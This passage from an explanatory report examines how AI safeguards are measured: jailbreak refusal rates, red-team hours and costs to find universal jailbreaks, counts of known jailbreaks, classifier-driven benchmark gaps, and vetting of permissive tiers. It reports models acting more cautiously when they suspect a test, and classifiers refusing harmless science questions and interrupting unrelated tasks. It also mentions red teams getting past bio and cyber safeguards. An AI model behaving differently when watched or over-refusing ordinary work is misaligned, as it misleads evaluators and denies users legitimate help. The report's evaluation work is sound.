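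Weaker trained refusals matter less for Fable than for Mythos because Fable's classifiers block many of the same requests. Weaker refusals matter most in the vetted tiers, where Anthropic relaxes the classifiers.

Most tests of trained refusals may also overstate how often a model refuses in ordinary use, because the model may behave more carefully when a prompt looks like a test. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model.

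OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, but a single layer of protection isn't enough. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but repeated attempts clearly improve the attacker's chances. Account monitoring is useful because it can detect the failed attempts.

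### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how much work its own specialists need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, expert effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. UKTN (2025) adds that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

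The improvement is uneven even within one model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that getting help with a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful categories in the same model took about ten minutes. He attributed the progress to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models being naturally harder to fool. Developers have evidently spent most on the areas where they fear a catastrophe. Customers who read that a model's safeguards withstood hours of attack therefore need to know which subject was tested.

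The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had also got past cybersecurity safeguards, obtaining hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. That is a short time, but the team includes some of the world's best attackers, and "hacking tips" could mean anything from textbook advice to a working exploit.

The AI Security Institute also found dozens of vulnerabilities in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026 it announced an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Automation makes results measured in expert hours harder to interpret, because a later attacker may need more computing power and less skill. Expert hours also don't measure the effort of people who copy a jailbreak after its discoverer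 posts it online. How long they can use it depends on how quickly the developer fixes it.

Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The endorsement carries some weight because the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had just restricted the model. But the wording is Anthropic's, and its statement gives no hours or success rates to compare with the British results.

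### Prices and counts from private testers

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

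FAR.AI tested the four models under identical conditions, so its comparison is more reliable than one between different developers' system cards. The $14,000 is only a lower bound, and someone with more money or a better idea might still succeed. That sum would deter a bored teenager but is unlikely to deter a ransomware gang. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel reportedly cost $1.2 million, and an attacker with a similar budget could treat the jailbreak as a minor expense.

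0DIN tested successive Claude models against jailbreaks it already knew and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The decline is encouraging, but the last test was cut short when Anthropic withdrew Fable, and Hall expected the Fable count to rise. Each jailbreak also counts equally, whether it unlocks one harmless answer or everything.

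### Why Fable and Mythos score differently

Benchmark tables sometimes give separate scores for Fable and Mythos. The gap between them mostly measures how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary work and how good the substitute is, rather than how strong the barrier is.

Fable's classifiers redirect some requests to a substitute Opus model. If this happens on a share s of tasks, and on those tasks Mythos averages m while Fable averages f with the substitute's help, the gap in the overall score is s(m − f). In the latest results, only the Terminal-Bench-Science row has scores for both versions, and the gap there is 0.7 points. The safeguards could have produced that gap by interrupting 3.5% of tasks and lowering the average score on them by 20 points, or by interrupting 1% and lowering it by 70.

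A larger gap isn't evidence of stronger protection. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which arose because cyber safeguards mistakenly interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two gaps also come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that the safeguards became seven times less intrusive between versions.

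The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's safeguards refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have refused at least 37% of the questions. On the company's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.22 points, because few of the tasks were in the subjects the safeguards cover.

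None of these test-takers was trying to get round the safeguards, so the gap might be the same whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker for ten minutes or for 1,000 hours.

Cybersecurity benchmark scores would show more about what the public tier withholds. On CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, Anthropic's comparison table gives 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and no figure for Fable 5.2. If Fable scored 5% with its safeguards on, that would at least show that they work against users who don't try to evade them. Anthropic could then have skilled attackers take the same test through Fable and report how much of the 76.3% they recovered. That result would be the best single measure of whether the two tiers are separate in practice.

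The substitute model needs testing too. paddo reports that every successful attack in the system card's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the substitute. This limits what a misuser gains, since they get only the weaker model's abilities. But an honest customer whose harmless request triggers a classifier may also end up with a model that is easier to attack.

### What programme figures could show about vetting

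Even a perfect classifier on the public tier wouldn't stop someone who had lied their way into a more permissive tier, so testing the vetting requires separate evidence. The more prominent figures, such as membership numbers from Anthropic and OpenAI and Anthropic's targets for answering applications, mostly concern the programmes' size and speed, which don't show how well applicants are vetted.

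Several other figures would be more informative, though each could mislead on its own:

| Figure | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications refused, with reasons | Whether the checks turn anyone away | Many refusals may be honest people with missing documents |
| Members removed for misuse | Whether monitoring leads to action | A low number could mean honest members or poor detection |
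| Time from first misuse to closing the account | How much an intruder could do | It leaves out misuse that nobody found |
| Honest applicants wrongly refused | What the checks cost defenders | Those who give up and never appeal may go uncounted |
| False applications approved in an outside audit | Whether a prepared liar can get in | Auditors may be less skilled than a foreign intelligence service |

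Anthropic and OpenAI probably have most of the data for the first three rows. Figures on time to detection would be particularly useful, given how long the April use of Mythos Preview seems to have gone unnoticed.

An invented example shows how accurate vetting has to be. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a permissive tier, 100 of them intend harm, and the developer approves 90% of the honest applicants. If vetting stops 95 of the 100, about one approved user in 1,800 intends harm. If it stops only 80, the share is about one in 450. Where misuse does a thousand times as much harm as honest use does good, the earlier formula implies that the programme is worthwhile only if fewer than about one approved user in a thousand intends harm. It would therefore be worthwhile in the first case and harmful in the second, although the number of approved users would be almost the same.

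An outside audit could help tell these cases apart. With the developer's permission but without its reviewers' knowledge, auditors would submit applications from invented people with plausible companies and documents, then count the approvals. If 60 such applications were all rejected, the true success rate for applicants of that quality would probably be below 5%. The outside auditors that six companies have promised under the White House accord could run this test. They would also need to try passing an approved account to someone else, because even a system that rejects every false applicant may not stop an outsider from using an approved customer's login.

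### Measuring harm

It is much harder to find out whether tiered access reduces harm. FAR.AI's results suggest that someone who finds Fable's safeguards too expensive to break can sometimes get help from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for under $300. Fable's safeguards are more likely to prevent harm when the work needs one of the strongest models.

Counting attacks before and after a programme begins wouldn't isolate its effect, because models, attackers and defences also change. The companies' threat reports can't show a trend either, because they describe selected cases.

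The benefit to defenders would be easier to measure. When a developer has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could draw lots to decide who gets access first. After three months, an independent team could compare how many serious flaws the admitted and waiting organisations had repaired, and how long the repairs took. Break-ins would be a more direct measure, but they are rare enough that the study might need hundreds of organisations to find a difference.

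Investigators could record which model an intruder used whenever a victim's logs or a seized computer reveal it. If intruders repeatedly used restricted models, that would show they were getting around the restrictions. If they mostly used open-weight models, that could mean the restrictions worked, or that attackers had never needed anything better. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by checking whether failed attacks would have succeeded with a stronger model, ideally by rerunning them with one on a copy of the victim's network.
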